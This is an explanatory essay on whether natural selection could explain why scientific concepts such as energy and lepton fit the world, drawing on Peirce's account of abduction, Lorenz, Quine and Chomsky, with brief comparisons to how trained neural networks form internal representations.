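# Could evolution have shaped scientific concepts such as energy and lepton, and do learned representations track the world?

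## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Philosophers and scientists have asked since Darwin's time whether evolution can explain why human ideas fit the world as well as they do. The concepts of physics are the hardest to explain this way. Energy is a quantity that physicists calculate from the motion, position and other properties of a system, and its total stays the same as long as nothing enters or leaves. A lepton is a particle, such as the electron or the neutrino, that has no known parts and is unaffected by the strong force that binds atomic nuclei. All human ancestors used energy and had leptons in every atom of their bodies, but none of them lived longer or raised more children by thinking about either. Yet people use these concepts to make accurate predictions. For instance, the predicted strength of the electron's magnetism agrees with measurement to better than one part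 in a billion.

A related question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Training shapes a network's internal states to suit its task, much as evolution shaped animals' brains to suit their ancestors' lives. In both cases, we can ask whether the internal states of the network or brain correspond to anything outside the conditions that produced them.

### Three questions that run together

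"Did evolution give us the concept of a lepton?" contains three questions. Did natural selection favour the concept itself? Did it favour the faculty (the mental capacity) people use to form it? Would a yes to either question make the concept likely to fit the world?

Evolution surely did not shape a concept such as lepton, because the concept is far too young and people learn it from teachers and textbooks. It could still have shaped the faculty behind the concept, since an ability to work out hidden causes from visible signs may well have helped people track animals by their footprints. But even if it did, a faculty that worked on footprints could go badly wrong on particles. A concept could also fit the world even if selection favoured neither it nor the faculty behind it, because something else, such as experiment, made it fit.

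In *Spencerism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Hinzen similarly distinguishes a concept's origin from its function. He argues that usefulness can explain why a concept survives and spreads, but not why anyone had it in the first place. He compares the jawbone, which reptiles use for cracking and mammals use for hearing, so its structure alone does not determine its function. The biological half of his argument is fairly secure, since Darwinians agree that selection does not explain how a particular helpful mutation arises. However, he reports that the philosopher Karen Neander gives selection a creative role, because each round of it changes which variants are likely to appear next.

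### Concepts, representations, adaptations and by-products

In this report, a concept is a mental representation that someone uses to sort and think about things of one kind. A child with the concept of a dog recognizes an unfamiliar poodle as a dog and expects it to bark. De Benedetto (2024), in *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, distinguishes the concept from the term (the word "dog") and from the category (the dogs themselves). This distinction also helps in physics, because leptons existed billions of years before anyone had the word or the concept.

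De Benedetto also doubts that all scientific concepts work like the concept of a dog. He argues that some, including force and gene, are closer to "things to take on vacation", a concept people put together to serve a goal. If he is right, whether such a concept fits the world depends partly on what scientists want it for.

Representation is a wider notion than concept. A representation is an internal state of a mind or network that stands for something and helps guide what the system does. When an insect crosses a frog's field of view, a signal runs from eye to brain and sets off the tongue. That signal is a representation but hardly a concept, since we have no grounds to think the frog reasons with it. Many philosophers add that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives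 the case of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that a cat is there. A theory on which her belief stands for whatever causes it implies that the belief stands for "a cat or a small fox" and that Joan has made no mistake, which is absurd.

An adaptation is a heritable trait that spread because it helped its bearers reproduce. The same encyclopedia entry gives Neander's example of an antelope herd in which a new form of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, spreads. The new form takes up more oxygen, so its bearers can climb higher, eat richer summer pasture, resist disease better and leave more young. Every link in that chain helped the trait spread, so the question "what is it an adaptation for?" may have several true answers.

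A by-product is a trait that exists because it comes with an adaptation, not because selection favoured it. For example, the antelope's blood is red because the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin that binds oxygen is red, but the colour of the blood in its veins does nothing for the animal.

### What the frog's detector tracks

A well-known set of experiments on frogs gives a more exact sense of what it means for a representation to fit the world. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from optic nerve fibres while using magnets to move objects in front of the frog's eye. One of the four main kinds of fibre they found responded to a small dark object with a curved edge when it came into view and moved about, but not to the straight edge of a large object.

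The experimenters then waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, and the fibre did not fire. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, it fired strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, it again did not fire. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will starve among food that does not move, and will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. Texas Tech University's *How Do Predators Detect Their Prey* adds that frogs snap at moving flies as soon as they stop being tadpoles, with no practice. The tendency is inborn, but learning can adjust it. Mesich (2021) describes fire-bellied toads that learned to snap faster after snapping brought them food.

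Snapping at small, dark, moving things works for a frog in a pond, because most of them are edible there. In a laboratory, the same frog will also swallow lead pellets that someone sends past it.

A representation tracks a feature of the world when it varies with that feature, including in conditions other than those that shaped it. The frog's detector does not track food, because its signal matches the presence of food in the pond but not when the frog is shown pellets. It does track small, dark, moving things rather well, since its response stayed much the same when Lettvin and colleagues dimmed the light about three-hundredfold. So it makes little sense to say that a detector "tracks the world" without naming the feature and the range of conditions over which the claim is supposed to hold.

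We also can't infer from an animal's needs which feature it tracks. The neuroethologist Ewert found that toads treat a moving shape as prey, within limits, when it is long in the direction of its movement, but not when it is long across that direction. In an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Dretske describes ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets. Following magnetic north takes them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live, but a bar magnet held nearby will lead them up to their deaths. They track the local magnetic field, and they track oxygen only as long as nobody interferes with that field.

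Philosophers disagree about what the frog's signal means. Ruth Millikan says it means "frog food", because snapping benefited frogs by getting them food. Neander says "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutrition and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that did not exist. Others say "fly", or that there is no definite answer. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, objects that nothing about meaning follows directly from the fact that fly-catching is an adaptation. Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World*, proposes choosing the reading that fits the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour, which seems more promising than comparing intuitions. We can test what the signal tracks without settling what it means, by offering the frog a pellet and a fly and seeing whether the signal differs.

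Human concepts can fail in the same way as the detector. People think of a table as solid all through, which works well in a kitchen, but Hinzen notes that physics describes the table's atoms as mostly empty space.

### Three processes that keep what succeeds

Natural selection, theory testing and neural network training all keep what does well and drop or alter what does badly. They differ in what counts as doing well and in where new candidates come from.

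In natural selection, the candidates are variant genes, and a gene does well by leaving more copies in the next generation. Mutations arise independently of what the organism needs. Pinker and Bloom (1990) call natural selection the only successful account of how complex biological structure arose, and few biologists would disagree. Selection favors true representations only so far as they help an animal reproduce.

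In science the candidates are hypotheses. Someone proposes one, works out what should happen if it is correct, and checks whether it does. Hypotheses that agree with observation survive, and the author of a failed one usually loses no more than some time and pride. The psychologist William James, whom Hinzen quotes, thought in 1880 that new ideas begin as accidents of an unstable brain, which the outer world then keeps or destroys. Herbert Simon, in a passage that Dennett (1974) quotes, held that human problem solving involves only "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". Neither remark explains why the trials so often include a good one, and a physicist does not seem to try hypotheses at random. Experimenters also deliberately create new conditions in which to test their own theories, which matters for tracking.

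In training, the candidates are settings of a network, and doing well means having a small error on the task. The training program calculates which way to change the settings, whereas mutations are accidental. This large difference is a reason not to rely too heavily on the word "selection". Ellerman (2014) makes a similar complaint about biology in *Four Ways from Universal to Particular*. He points out that a loose definition of "selectionist" would cover Darwinian evolution, the immune system, the growth of an embryo and Chomsky's account of how children acquire grammar, although the last two work differently from the first two.

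### How a network learns, and what it brings to the data

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, applies a simple operation such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes the result on. The last layer's output is the network's prediction. During most of their early training, the models behind chatbots predict the next word or word fragment in a text.

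At first the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The training program compares each prediction with the right answer and computes an error. It then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes

w − η × (∂E/∂w),

where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

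For example, a network might have a single weight that multiplies its input. If the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, then the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. ∂E/∂w is −16, so with η at 0.1 the weight rises from 1 to 2.6. The next prediction is 5.2, much closer to 6. Large networks do this with billions of weights and an enormous number of examples.

The network's internal activations are the numbers that its middle layers compute on the way from an input to a prediction. Programmers do not choose them. In ordinary training the error depends only on the final output, so the activations can take any form that leads to good predictions. Researchers have to find out afterwards whether some of them represent, for example, the speed of a ball. They do this by changing the input and observing which activations change, much as Lettvin's group did with the frog.

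Data alone never determine how a learner generalises. If a learner has seen the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the rules y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit. At x = 4 the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 10, and nothing in the three points favours either answer, yet almost everyone picks the first. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. In a network it comes from the arrangement of the layers, the starting weights and the way the training program adjusts those weights. In a person it comes from some mixture of inheritance, upbringing and schooling, and much of the dispute is about how much each contributes.

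### Who holds what

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher, argued that people guess nature's laws correctly too often for chance to explain, so the mind must have some natural aptitude for guessing them. The linguist Noam Chomsky agrees that the mind limits which hypotheses people can form, but replies that natural selection cannot have prepared anyone for modern physics. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher, believed that the mind comes to reflect the order of the environment through experience. Jerry Fodor defended concept nativism, the view that concepts are innate and that experience triggers them rather than teaching them.

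W. V. Quine expected selection to reward truth, because creatures would die out if their generalisations kept failing. Stephen Stich answers that a false belief can be safer than a true one, so selection need not produce true beliefs or sound reasoning. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, goes further and claims that selection eliminates accurate perception and favours perception tuned to reproductive payoff. Alvin Plantinga argues that anyone who believes in evolution without God has lost the reason to trust human beliefs, including that one.

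Neural network researchers are divided along similar lines. Some expect that a network will have to model whatever produced its data in order to predict that data well enough. Others expect it to learn a collection of shortcuts that work on the training examples and fail elsewhere.

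## Peirce's case that the mind is fitted to guess nature's laws

Peirce (1839–1914) came to this question as a working scientist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* credits him with founding American pragmatism, but he earned his living from chemistry and geodesy, the measurement of the Earth. He spent thirty years with the United States Coast Survey, according to Nubiola's *Abduction or the logic of surprise* (2005). It puzzled him that researchers ever hit on correct hypotheses, and in a 1910 letter he called their frequent success the most surprising of all the wonders of the universe.

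### Abduction, and what comes after it

Suppose a woman walks into a room and finds a handful of white beans on a table, near several bags of beans. She finds that one bag holds only white beans, so she guesses that the handful came from it. Peirce used this example in "Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis" (1878, reprinted in *Chance, Love, and Logic*, 1923). If she had taken a handful from a bag she knew held only white beans, she could have deduced that the handful was white without looking. If she had taken a handful from an unknown bag, found it all white and concluded that the whole bag was white, that would have been induction. Her guess differs from both because it concerns an event she did not see.

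Peirce first called this kind of reasoning "hypothesis", and later "retroduction" or "abduction". Abduction is the step of reasoning that proposes a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, gives the form in which Peirce set it out in 1903, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
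3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, explain that abduction is meant to end only in a question worth investigating. The inquirer then deduces predictions from hypothesis A and tests a sample of them by induction. If those predictions hold, the inquirer gains some confidence in A.

The explanation of gas pressure involved all three. According to Boyle's law, doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli guessed that a gas consists of tiny particles that fly about and hit the walls of its container. If he was right, squeezing the particles into half the space would make them hit the walls about twice as often, and Boyle's law would follow as a matter of course. Peirce thought that physicists had been right to neglect this idea as long as Boyle's law was the only evidence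 for it. It became credible when they connected it with the theory of heat and with new experiments. For instance, a gas that expands without doing work loses a very little heat, which shows that its particles attract each other slightly. So the pressure can't come from the particles repelling one another, and must come from their motion.

The three-line form of abduction describes how someone adopts a hypothesis A but not how A occurred to them, because A already appears in the second line. Peirce saw this, and wrote that nobody can infer A this way until its whole content is already present in the premise. He needed something else to explain where good hypotheses come from.

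### The argument from few guesses

Peirce made his case many times between the 1870s and 1910, and the wording varies, but the argument comes to this:

1. An enormous number of hypotheses would account for any given set of facts.
2. Scientists have nonetheless reached true hypotheses, or nearly true ones, after a few guesses.
3. Someone who guessed at random would almost never manage this.
4. So human guesses must lean towards the truth.

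Peirce liked to list hypotheses to show how many an observation leaves open. In a 1903 Harvard lecture, quoted in Turrisi (2005), *Peirce's Vera Causa of Guessing*, he imagines a physicist who sees something new in his laboratory. The planets might have caused it, or an invisible spirit, or some word that the dowager empress of China spoke a year ago. Nobody takes these hypotheses seriously, but the observation itself doesn't rule them out. Nubiola quotes a similar example from 1901, in which a police chief could name a murderer by picking a name at random from the New York directory. Peirce claimed that the laws of attraction that would have fitted Kepler's account of the planets' orbits far outnumber the names in that directory. Looking for a simple law, as Newton did, doesn't remove the need to guess, because the idea that nature would be simple here was itself a guess.

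Peirce told the Harvard audience that a physicist gets pretty nearly the right hypothesis after two or three guesses, or a dozen at most.

Peirce also considered the objection that people began with magic and astrology and only gradually learned where to look. He replied that humans had worked on scientific problems for perhaps twenty thousand years, and that even ten times as long would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the time a random search should have taken to find the first scientific theory.

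This reply assumes that people try hypotheses one at a time, but a single observation can rule out a vast number together. Someone who notices that a laboratory effect appears only when a flame is lit, wherever the planets are, can reject every hypothesis that attributes the effect to the planets. If each observation removed half of the remaining candidates, forty observations would cut a trillion candidates to one. Peirce could still answer that the observer has to sort hypotheses into groups that can be rejected together, and that some ways of sorting them are useless. Knowing which similarities matter would then be part of what he was trying to explain.

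### How much the mind would have to supply

In *Guessing*, an essay from around 1907, Peirce estimated that a "fantastic being" might consider a trillion hypotheses for any phenomenon. We can use that number to measure how much help a successful guesser needs.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates into two equal halves. One bit cuts eight candidates to four, and three bits cut eight to one. To pick one candidate out of N therefore takes log₂ N bits, and

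log₂ (1,000,000,000,000) ≈ 39.9.

A person who picks the true hypothesis out of a trillion on the first try has used about 40 bits of information. That information did not come from the facts that prompted the guess, because by assumption all trillion hypotheses explain those facts. Peirce concludes that it came from the person's own mind.

Allowing several guesses makes little difference. With a dozen tries, the chance of success at random is 12 in a trillion, and the missing information falls only from 39.9 bits to 36.3. In the Harvard lecture, Peirce spoke of "trillions of trillions" of hypotheses, which would raise the missing information to about 80 bits for a single guess.

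The mind's leaning toward true hypotheses can be weak by everyday standards and still close such a gap. A mind with a one-in-twelve chance of picking the true hypothesis on each try will usually be wrong, but it has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding within a dozen tries. This fits Peirce's description of human insight as wrong more often than right, though not overwhelmingly so.

Some of the missing bits might have come from observation, if people notice more than they realise. In *Guessing*, Peirce recalls that after someone stole his watch on a steamboat, he lined up about twenty waiters, chatted with each and found no clue. He told himself he had to name someone anyway, and at once felt certain of one man. A detective suspected somebody else, but a pawnbroker's description of whoever pawned the watch fitted Peirce's man. Picking one waiter from twenty takes about 4.3 bits, and Peirce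 supposed that he had unconsciously noticed signs of guilt.

An experiment Peirce ran with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow gave better evidence than the story. An apparatus pressed on a subject's finger and then changed the pressure, sometimes by less than one per cent. The subject rated his confidence that he could feel a difference, from zero to three, and then had to say whether the second pressure was greater or less. Turrisi reports that subjects who were sure they felt no difference still gave the right answer about three times in five.

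That result supports unconscious perception, but each answer carries very little information. When two answers are equally likely in advance, a source that is right 60 per cent of the time provides about 0.03 of a bit per answer. A person would need about 1,400 independent hints of that quality to get 40 bits. Unnoticed clues may help a detective more than this, but they seem of little use for guessing laws about things no one has ever seen.

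### The chick and the straight line

Peirce gave several explanations for why a mind would lean towards the truth, often without distinguishing them. Two matter here, and they involve different mechanisms.

Peirce explained the human ability to guess nature's laws by comparing it to animal instinct. He held that a newly hatched chick has an inborn idea of pecking and cannot think of anything else, so it doesn't have to search through every possible theory before it picks something up and eats it. He asked why humans alone should lack such a gift. Animals need some true notions of how bodies move and push to find food, and some true notions of what other animals will do to mate and raise young. Peirce regarded these notions as the seeds of physics and psychology. Chomsky kept the idea that the range of admissible hypotheses is limited but rejected Peirce's explanation for the limit.

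In "The Order of Nature" (1878), Peirce had already explained how selection might fit the mind to guess nature's laws. An animal could get by with ideas about space, time and force that agreed with the true ones only in ordinary cases. But an animal whose ideas also held up in a new situation would have an immense advantage, so selection would keep favouring more correct ideas. Peirce was therefore claiming that selection can favour ideas that track the world, and not only ideas that work in familiar conditions. Whether it generally does so is a separate dispute, and a year earlier he had granted that on unpractical subjects pleasant illusions might serve an animal better than truth.

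Even in 1878, Peirce thought that natural selection could not explain why ideas of space, time and force apply to nature with such extraordinary accuracy. He suspected "some secret here which remains to be discovered".

His other explanation borrows a phrase from Galileo, *il lume naturale*, the natural light. Peirce observed that Galileo's mechanics owed surprisingly little to experiment. Galileo relied mostly on common sense and assumed that the true theory would be simple and natural. In "The Architecture of Theories" (1891), Peirce explained why that worked, and he returned to the explanation in *How to Theorize* (1903), one of his Lowell Lectures in Boston. He took the example of the straight line:

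1. Many families of curves share the property that exactly one member of the family passes through any two points. In pure geometry, nothing makes the straight ones special.
2. The laws of dynamics do make them special, and because of those laws light travels along them.
3. People see by means of light, so they recognise straight lines easily and find them simple.
4. When people wonder how a body moves if nothing disturbs it, a straight line is the natural guess.
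5. The guess is right, because the laws that govern the light also govern the body.

In this explanation, the guess fits the world because the same laws shape both the guesser's habits and the thing guessed about. A solitary creature that never died or reproduced could come to prefer straight lines in the same way, by using its eyes. So the explanation does not require selection to have favoured anyone for thinking about undisturbed bodies. If it is right, the preference could be a by-product of sight, or something each person learns afresh.

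This explains less than Peirce hoped, because everything in the universe is a product of its laws, including stones, which can't guess them. A law must also leave a usable trace in the mind, and that trace can mislead. Newton's first law holds that an undisturbed body moves in a straight line at constant speed. The natural light gave people the straight line but not the constant speed, because friction slows nearly everything on Earth and so experience suggests that motion dies away on its own. Aristotle concluded that a moving thing needs something to keep it moving, even though his own body obeyed Newton's laws.

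Paavola reports that Peirce also gave other reasons. Some depend on his metaphysics, in which mind and matter are continuous, and in a few late passages Peirce says that good hypotheses come from God. A reader can reject all of these reasons and still accept the arguments about the chick and the straight line.

### What changed between 1883 and 1903

Peirce did not always think that logic needed a guessing instinct. In "A Theory of Probable Inference" (1883) he objected to explaining the validity of induction and hypothesis by "a special adaptation of the mind to the universe", which some people supposed makes true theories more likely to occur to us. If induction and hypothesis need such a premise, he argued, they are not valid in themselves but are deductions from an unstated assumption about the mind.

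In 1883 Peirce rejected the use of the mind's adaptation to support the logic, but he did not deny the adaptation itself. In the same paper he described all human knowledge as a development of inborn animal instincts, and five years earlier he had called the mind strongly adapted to understanding the world.

By the Lowell Lectures of 1903, Peirce had come to hold that if a few laws pervade the universe and the mind developed under them, we should expect the mind to guess those laws correctly or nearly so. He also told his audience that in his 1883 paper he had been so preoccupied with induction that he had confused abduction with a special kind of induction.

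The change makes sense because testing a hypothesis is different from proposing one. We can learn about a bag of beans from a fair sample whether or not our minds suit the universe, so induction needs no special gift. But we can't use rules of sampling to decide what to test. Once Peirce had separated the two jobs, he could keep his old view of induction and still hold that abduction needs such a gift.

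### Where Peirce expected the natural light to fail

Peirce limited this gift for guessing to instincts about forces and other minds. In *How to Theorize*, he granted that the natural light weakens as we pass from the most general laws to special ones, such as the laws of electricity. He thought that analogy with known laws largely takes its place there.

Peirce was more pessimistic in 1891. He wrote that the further physics moves from phenomena that have directly influenced the growth of the mind, the less we can expect its laws to be "simple", meaning made up of a few ideas that come naturally to us. He had made the same point in 1878 about the law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, which seems simple because multiplying one quantity by another comes easily to us. He doubted that anyone would have discovered the law of the solar system if multiplication came no more easily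 than raising a number to its own power.

Peirce applied this to atoms. He thought there was very little reason to expect simple laws there, doubted that the laws of mechanics hold for single atoms, and suggested that atoms might move in more than three dimensions. He also reasoned that if there were trillions of possible theories, and the world's mathematical physicists took half a century to test each one, they were unlikely to add much solid knowledge in his lifetime.

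Peirce applied this limit even to geometry. He wrote that the axioms of geometry express our inborn conception of space, and that they deserve trust as far as their truth could have influenced the formation of the mind. That gives no reason to think them exact. Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed the year after Peirce died, supported this caution. It implies that space near a massive body departs slightly from Euclid's geometry.

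The forecast about atoms did much less well. Peirce was right that mechanics would fail there, but between 1897 and his death in 1914 physicists found the electron (the first known lepton) and the atomic nucleus, even though he had expected inborn ideas to be of little help at that scale. Either the leaning reaches much further than he thought, or physicists had acquired some other way of narrowing their guesses. His own remark about analogy supports the second explanation, since known laws can suggest the form of unknown ones. In 1891 he had hoped for a more ambitious guide. He believed that the laws of nature had themselves evolved, and that a history of their evolution would show physicists what kinds of law to expect.

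Einstein felt the same difficulty. De Waal (2016), in *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein*, describes him as deeply puzzled that humans can comprehend the world at all. Einstein thought that the basic concepts of physics are free inventions that can't be logically derived from experience, and that they move further from the senses as theories cover more. De Waal proposes that abduction is the logical process Einstein was missing. This may well be a fair description of what physicists do, but calling the process an inference doesn't explain why it succeeds where, as de Waal grants, common sense is apt to mislead us.

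### Does the record show what Peirce thought it showed?

Peirce's case depends on the claim that scientists needed few guesses, but he never published a count. Books on the history of science mostly describe hypotheses that worked, while the failures stay in notebooks or are never written down. Galileo, Peirce's favourite case, at first thought that a falling body's speed grows in proportion to the distance it has fallen, but it grows in proportion to the time. He also explained the tides by the Earth's motion and dismissed the Moon's influence. The story of the watch has the same weakness, because Peirce would have been unlikely to write it up thirty years later if he had accused the wrong waiter. He knew the danger, and one of his 1878 rules for testing a hypothesis was to record the failures as honestly as the successes.

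Yet forgotten failures alone won't make up for odds of a trillion to one. If a thousand scientists each make a dozen guesses about the same phenomenon, and historians remember only the correct one, those 12,000 guesses reduce the missing information from 39.9 bits to about 26. To reduce it to zero, we would need something like a million scientists with a million forgotten guesses each.

Hindsight causes more trouble. We judge that a scientist "found the true theory" after seeing which theory lasted, and we count theories that are only approximately true. Peirce himself wrote that the simple formulas of physics are rarely if ever exactly true, and Boyle's law is only approximate. Suppose a million of the trillion hypotheses would have been close enough to count as successes. A single guess then needs only 20 bits to succeed, and the shortfall for the thousand scientists is about six bits.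 These numbers are invented, as was Peirce's trillion. He got it by imagining a being that treats every event in history as a possible cause, and he gave no reason why all of its hypotheses should count as equally likely.

Peirce's own statements about how often guesses succeed also differ. In 1903 he held that human insight is wrong more often than it is right. In 1910 he wrote that only a relatively small proportion of good abductions had turned out quite false. The word "good" may reconcile the two statements, but then we need a way to tell which guesses were good without looking at how they turned out.

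Peirce's case seems to support only the modest claim that scientists do not guess at random among all conceivable hypotheses. They don't have to test, for example, whether the dowager empress influenced the result. But this does not establish how strongly they lean toward some hypotheses over others, or how much of that leaning is inborn. A physicist could easily have acquired 40 bits of it in ten years of learning physics.

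The argument may also be circular. K. T. Fann argued in 1970 that the mind's affinity with nature is itself a hypothesis that people can only have reached by abduction, so it can't be used to show that abduction is trustworthy. Peirce had already warned in 1910 that his argument from the history of science was itself an abduction and might beg the question.

Bellucci and Pietarinen accept the circle but deny that it is vicious. For Peirce, they argue, deduction, induction and abduction are irreducible to one another, so any justification of abduction must use abduction. The circle is not vicious, in their view, because we start with only the hypothesis that we have some power to guess correctly, and then test it like any other, by checking past guesses one by one to see how they fared. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the justification depend on the historical record again. A fair test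 would need a list of guesses that someone drew up before knowing which had succeeded.

Fann's objection weakens Peirce's explanation less than his justification. Someone who already accepts that physics has succeeded, and wants to know why, can appeal to the history of the human mind without arguing in a circle, just as a doctor can use her eyes to study how eyes work.

### Hope in place of a record

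Peirce had another defence of abduction, which does not depend on how often guesses succeed. In *How to Theorize* he called it "the justification of desperation". Neither deduction nor induction can produce a new idea, so anyone who refuses to guess gives up hope of explaining anything. In a draft letter of 1905 he distinguished the cause of abduction's validity, which is that the mind formed under natural influences, from the reason for trusting it, which is that the alternative is despair. He compared this to the card game whist, where a player is sometimes right to act on a hopeful assumption, such as that her partner holds the one card that could still win the hand.

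This is sound advice. The whist player loses nothing by hoping, and neither does a researcher with no other way forward. But the player's hope isn't evidence of where the card is. Likewise, the researcher's hope would be just as reasonable in a universe whose laws humans could never grasp, so it isn't evidence that our concepts fit this one.

### Lorenz and Quine

In 1941 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz started from Immanuel Kant's philosophy and reached a position close to Peirce's explanation from instinct. Kant had argued that space, time and causality are forms that the mind brings to experience rather than learns from it. Lorenz agreed that each person has these forms from the start, but added that the species acquired them, because ancestors whose minds organised experience badly left fewer descendants. He compared them to a fish's fin, which develops in the egg and is suited to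 water before the fish ever swims.

A fin reflects some properties of water well enough for swimming, but a fish could not learn the chemistry of water from it. So Lorenz regarded the inborn categories as approximations that served the needs of a particular animal. Because his account relies on selection throughout, it cannot explain how a mind could fit a law that never affected anybody's survival, as Peirce did with the straight line.

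Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) concerns the sense of likeness that every generalisation depends on. Anyone who expects the next emerald to be green has already treated emeralds as alike and green as a colour that can be generalised from one emerald to the next. Quine concluded that people must be born with some standards of similarity, an inductive bias without which a child could not begin to learn from examples. He used natural selection to explain why these standards succeed. The theory of natural selection itself rests on induction, but Quine did not think this circularity was a problem, because in his view philosophy has no firmer ground than science from which to justify science.

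However, Quine thought that these inborn standards of similarity suit some tasks much better than others. We notice colour at once, and it helps us find fruit, but it plays almost no part in the basic laws of physics. Science therefore replaces the inborn standards with better ones. A marsupial mouse looks like an ordinary mouse to an untrained eye, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo because of their common descent. Chemists can go further and compare substances by their molecules, so they no longer need the original feeling of likeness.

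Quine credited natural selection with giving humans both an eye for colour and the ingenuity to see past it. On his account, this ingenuity works by trial and error, as people regroup things and keep the groupings that lead to better predictions. Energy and lepton are among these new groupings, which are far from the standards of similarity people are born with. Peirce thought trial and error was far too slow, so Quine's account must rely mainly on people's existing theories to narrow the possible groupings.

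## Chomsky's reply that selection could not have prepared us for physics

Noam Chomsky thought Peirce's account of scientific guessing also described how small children learn to talk. Almost every child masters the grammar of a language within a few years, from overheard speech that is incomplete and full of errors. In *Language and Mind*, Chomsky (1968) argued that no child could do this without being born disposed to consider only a few kinds of grammar. He credited Peirce with seeing that scientists need a similar restriction on their guesses, but he did not accept Peirce's reasons for expecting those guesses to be true.

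### What Chomsky kept from Peirce

A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" has to work out how to turn statements into questions. She could suppose that the first "is" moves to the front of the sentence, or that the "is" of the main clause does. Both rules fit what she has heard, but applying the first to "The dog that is barking is hungry" produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hardly ever make this mistake. Linguists disagree about how often children hear sentences that would show them the first rule is wrong. Chomsky's explanation is that children never consider that rule.

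Chomsky proposed that humans are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that every human language obeys. A child then only has to find out which of the few permitted grammars fits the speech around her. He pointed out that she must also reject some of that speech as mistaken, which she could hardly do if she had many grammars to choose from. The inborn principles must be restrictive enough to explain how children learn so much from so little, yet loose enough to permit every language people speak.

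Chomsky took from Peirce the idea that scientists, too, have a limited range of admissible hypotheses, meaning those a mind is disposed to consider. He complained that nobody had taken up Peirce's challenge to find out what the limit is.

Limiting the hypotheses someone considers helps only if the right one is still included. Suppose again that a trillion hypotheses would explain some set of facts. Someone who considers only a thousand of them can find the right one, if it is among them, with about ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations instead of forty. If the limit has nothing to do with the truth, the chance that the thousand include the right one is one in a billion, which is about the chance of correctly guessing the results of the thirty observations saved.

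Children learning to talk don't need this luck. As Chomsky noted, a language exists only in the minds of its speakers, and one whose grammar children could not guess would die out with the adults who spoke it. But electrons behave as they do whether or not anyone can guess how, so a limit that explains how children learn grammar does not explain why physicists find true theories.

### Why he doubted Peirce's explanations

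Peirce had compared scientists' guesses to a chick's inborn idea of pecking, and Chomsky remarked that he argued for this "not very persuasively". Chomsky didn't explain why, but earlier in the same lecture he had argued that human language has no real counterpart in animals. The more firmly a European robin intends to defend its territory, the faster it alternates high and low notes. Its song can express endlessly many degrees of that one intention, but nothing else. A person who says that the rise of multinational corporations threatens human freedom is not picking a point on any such scale.

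However, Chomsky accepted that people, like animals, have inborn mental structure. He cited experiments, including Lettvin's work on frogs, as evidence that the perception of lines, angles and movement depends on inborn wiring, and he expected the same to be true of humans.

Peirce also reasoned that the human mind is a product of nature's laws and so must have those laws built into it. Chomsky considered this argument "entirely without force", because a programmer could build a computer that obeys every law of physics and still responds to any data with an absurd theory. This is a good answer to Peirce's claim that the mind fits the laws by logical necessity. It is a weaker answer to his example of the straight line, where he described how the law could shape the mind through light and sight. Nobody has described a comparable process for leptons.

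That left natural selection, which Lorenz had favoured. Chomsky replied in 1968 that we can safely attribute the mind's structure to natural selection as long as we realise that the claim has "no substance", because it expresses only a belief that some natural explanation exists. Selection needs variants to work on, and nobody knew which variants of the human brain were physically possible. If only one kind of brain could support a human language, selection could not have favoured it over others that could. Twenty years later he argued that, in the case of physics, the appeal to selection was wrong.

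### The argument of 1988

*Language and Problems of Knowledge* (1988) grew out of lectures that Chomsky gave in Nicaragua. In it he allowed that chimpanzees might be born afraid of snakes because those without the fear did not survive to reproduce. He thought that nobody could seriously explain the human capacity to discover quantum theory in the same way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The experiences that shaped human evolution gave no hint of the problems that scientists would later face.
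2. So the ability to solve those problems could hardly have helped anyone reproduce.
3. Natural selection favours a trait only through its effect on reproduction.
4. So natural selection does not explain why our scientific ideas partly match the truth about the world.
5. So the match is largely a matter of luck.

Step 5 follows from step 4 only if nothing else explains the match. The obvious alternative explanation is experiment, since physicists drop theories that fail their tests. Chomsky could answer, as Peirce did, that experiments only help physicists choose among hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If none of those is close to the truth, testing will only eliminate them one by one. On this reading, the luck is in having good hypotheses to test.

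"Luck" also suggests that the odds were poor. But in 1968 Chomsky called it senseless to ask how probable it was that the human mind would reach its present state, or that someone would devise a particular theory, because nobody knew the laws involved. If he was right, nobody can calculate the odds of a match either. Step 5 is then better read as the claim that selection does not explain the match, which adds nothing to step 4.

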